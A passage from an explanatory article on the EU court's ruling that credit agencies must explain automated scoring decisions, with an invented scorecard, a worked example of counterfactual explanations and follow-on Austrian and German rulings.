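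The expert also proposed a way to check the formula. The company would list everyone it had scored by the same calculation in the six months before and after CK, with a minimum of 100 people. It would document how it reached each score, or at least 25 chosen by the court, and explain any score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's computer systems. This check is in effect forward simulation, with the disclosed formula as the predictor.

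### The Court's answer

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. The CJEU interpreted the right to information in Article 15(1)(h) in light of Article 22, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it (paragraphs 55–56). The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58).

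Under paragraph 59, neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. Publishing source code would presumably fail for the same reason, since readers of X's recommendation code often couldn't predict a feed from it. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse (paragraph 61).

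Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published days after the judgment, treats this as something every explanation must include, although the paragraph only allows a national court to accept it. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

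The Court neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. It objected to sending only a complex formula, whereas the expert had asked for a simple one with an explanation of its values. But it said the company must explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it reported to CK (65).

### An invented scorecard

The difference between a formula and a variation is easier to see with numbers. This scorecard is invented and has nothing to do with Dun & Bradstreet's real method. Like the apartment-price formula, it adds up separate terms:

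score = 430 + A(age) + D(district) + 8 × full years at address (up to 10) − 50 × overdue bills

A is 0 points for people under 25, 20 for those aged 25 to 34, 45 for those aged 35 to 49, and 60 for those 50 and over. D ranges from 0 to 50 points, depending on the district. The operator accepts anyone who scores at least 460.

The applicant is 31, lives in a district worth 10 points, has been at her address for two years and has one overdue bill on record. Her score is 430 + 20 + 10 + 16 − 50 = 426, so the operator refuses her. If the company sends her the formula without the values of A and D, she can't calculate even her own score. If it includes them, she can calculate anyone's score, but she has to work out for herself what would have made the difference. The variations give her that directly:

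| Her record | Points | Change that would have reversed the refusal by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 31 | 20 | Age 50 or over |
| District worth 10 points | 10 | A district worth at least 44 points |
| Two years at her address | 16 | At least seven years |
| One overdue bill | −50 | No overdue bills |

The table shows her which mistakes in her record are worth disputing. If she has already paid the bill, correcting the record raises her score to 476 and gets her the contract. If she has lived at her address for three years, correcting the record adds only 8 points, which is not enough to get her the contract.

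This scorecard is short enough that a patient applicant would learn more from the full formula and its values than from the table. But the Court's concern has some merit even for simple formulas, because people in the apartment experiments who could see a two-feature formula still misjudged its output.

### The nearest change that reverses a decision

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest changed input for which the model gives the desired outcome:

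x* = argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the person's data, f is the model, y′ is the outcome she wanted and d is a measure of distance. To find x* in practice, a program minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance they favour is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it puts years and euros on a common scale.

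For the invented scorecard, suppose this typical gap is 10 years for age, 4 years for time at an address and 1 for overdue bills, and leave the district fixed. These are some of the changes that would reverse the refusal:

| Change | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Age 35 and four years at the address | 4/10 + 2/4 = 0.90 |
| No overdue bills | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Seven years at the address | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Age 50 | 19/10 = 1.90 |

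The nearest change is to be four years older and to have moved in two years earlier. This is accurate, but she can't act on it. If the company stops the program from changing age, the nearest change is to have no overdue bills. The company also has to choose the scale. Most people have no overdue bills, so the real median deviation would probably be zero, and the company would have to divide by some other number. These choices give the company a good deal of freedom over which reason a customer hears.

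The judgment doesn't use the term "counterfactual explanation" and doesn't require the variation to be the nearest one.

### What the applicant can predict

A variation shows only how the model treats data close to one person's. Suppose the company tells the applicant that she would have passed without the overdue bill. She then assures her neighbour, who is 23, moved in when she did and has no overdue bills, that the operator will accept him. His score is 430 + 0 + 10 + 16 = 456, and the operator refuses him. LIME's explanations can also fail for inputs unlike the one they describe.

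Even her own future score is hard to predict by varying one input at a time, because some of her data change together. In four years she will have turned 35 and spent four more years at her address, and her score will then be 483 if nothing else changes and the company keeps the same scorecard. The table, which changes each input separately, suggests that she has to stay at her address for another five years.

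It may help the applicant to know that being 50 would have reversed the refusal, even though she can't change her age. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result. This explanation doesn't give her anything she can change, but it does show that age affected the result, which she may want to challenge.

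She can't learn from any of this whether the score is wrong. A credit score predicts whether a customer will pay, so refusing her is an error if she would have paid. The variations show which side of the cutoff she falls on, but not how many people just below it pay their bills. The operator can't find out whether she would have paid either, because without a contract she has no bills to pay. The pneumonia data had a similar gap, since nobody could observe how asthmatics would have fared without intensive care.

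To reason about errors, she would need to know how often people with scores like hers fail to pay, which the expert's list doesn't include. The 100 comparison cases would show whether the company applied its formula consistently, but not whether the formula predicts well. A variation helps with errors only indirectly, by exposing a false entry in her record or a reason that seems implausible, such as a district that outweighs years of paid bills.

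She also has to trust the company's account of how changed data would affect her score, because she can't run the model herself. A company that misreports a score could misreport this too. The GDPR lets her check that her personal data are correct, as the Court confirms in paragraph 63, but the judgment doesn't give her a general right to test the explanation against other people's scores.

### Gaming and trade secrets

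Companies have reasons to keep such explanations short. Someone who knows that time at an address counts might keep her score up by not reporting a move. The risk depends on which input she changes. If she pays an overdue bill, she is doing what the lender wants.

A single letter explaining how changed inputs would alter a decision reveals little about the scoring formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw it as an advantage that a company can provide such counterfactual explanations without disclosing its model's internals. However, a competitor that collected thousands of these letters could work out much of a simple scorecard from the points at which decisions change.

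Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person asking for the explanation may see (74 and 76). Disclosure can be full or partial (73), but the person shouldn't be left with no information at all (70). The Court doesn't decide whether a scoring formula is a trade secret.

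Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the result in advance (75).

An authority may therefore see the formula while the applicant is told only how changes to her data would change the result. If the authority checks those examples against the formula, she gets some protection from false ones, and the company doesn't have to reveal its method to her. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the ruling a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

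### How courts have applied the ruling

The CJEU interpreted EU law but left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority sent credit agencies a circular (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the explanation must concern the individual's own case. It mentioned variations as one option and reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

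On 28 May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a complaint from 2018 (PPC Land, *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*). The agency had called its method secret without specifying which parts, and had not given the court the details despite repeated requests. The court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its logic. The agency is probably the one CK fought, because both merged on 29 September 2021. Here too, it had reported "very good creditworthiness", but this time to the companies that asked about the complainant.

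Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can use the right. The CJEU held in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. But on 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that the person must show more than the possibility of such a decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority later ordered the credit agency to explain its logic to him, and a lower court dismissed the agency's complaint against that order. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had used the score to make a concrete decision about him.

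Under that reading, people can use Article 15(1)(h) only after a decision has affected them. They can't use it to find out, before applying for a contract, how paying off a bill would change their score.

In a parallel case decided the same day, the court held that general economic statistics used in scoring are not personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. People therefore can't obtain these statistics through the general right to see their own data. The court did not decide whether an agency must disclose them as part of its scoring logic. The statistics behind the district points in the invented scorecard might fall into this category.

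A German court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain which factors lay behind one person's score of 85.96%, PPC Land reports. Under the LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a court presumes that a score heavily influenced a company's decision if the company paid for the score, unless someone proves otherwise. That makes it easier for a refused customer to show that the score mattered, but she must still point to a decision. *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), another German ruling, likewise denied an injunction against scoring to someone who had not shown that a decision rested on the score.

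Sometimes the person may do better to challenge the automated decision itself. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found that the agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22 with a score that led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically. The campaign group noyb says such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. After the complaint, KSV1870 recalculated the customer's score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

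The CJEU may rule again on automated credit scoring. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, noted another request for a ruling under Article 22.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR had not changed by early December 2026, but the regulation is under revision. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The package's changes to the EU's AI Act are already in force. The member states agreed on their position on the data protection changes in October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the member states can negotiate.

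White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed narrowing it, which could reduce what people can ask to see. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights at work.
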